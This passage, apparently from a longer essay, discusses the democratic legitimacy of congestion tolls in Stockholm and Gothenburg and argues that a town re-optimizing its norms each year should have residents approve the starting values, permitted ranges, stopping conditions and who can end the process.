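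Legal authority doesn't settle who should decide. Stockholm's governing party introduced tolls after promising not to, and the lack of democratic legitimacy became the most frequent argument against them. The referendum helped, but only the city's voters could decide, even though drivers from surrounding municipalities also paid. Some of those municipalities held their own votes, and a majority of all the votes combined opposed the tolls. Eliasson points out that this total is skewed, because the only surrounding municipalities that held a vote were those where polls showed a majority against the tolls. Gothenburg's council kept its tolls even though voters rejected them in a referendum.

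A town that plans to re-optimize its norms every year should therefore ask residents or their representatives to approve the first set of numbers, the range within which each norm may change, the outcomes that will stop the process, and who can end it. A new tax rate outside that range would need a new vote, however well it scores in the simulation.
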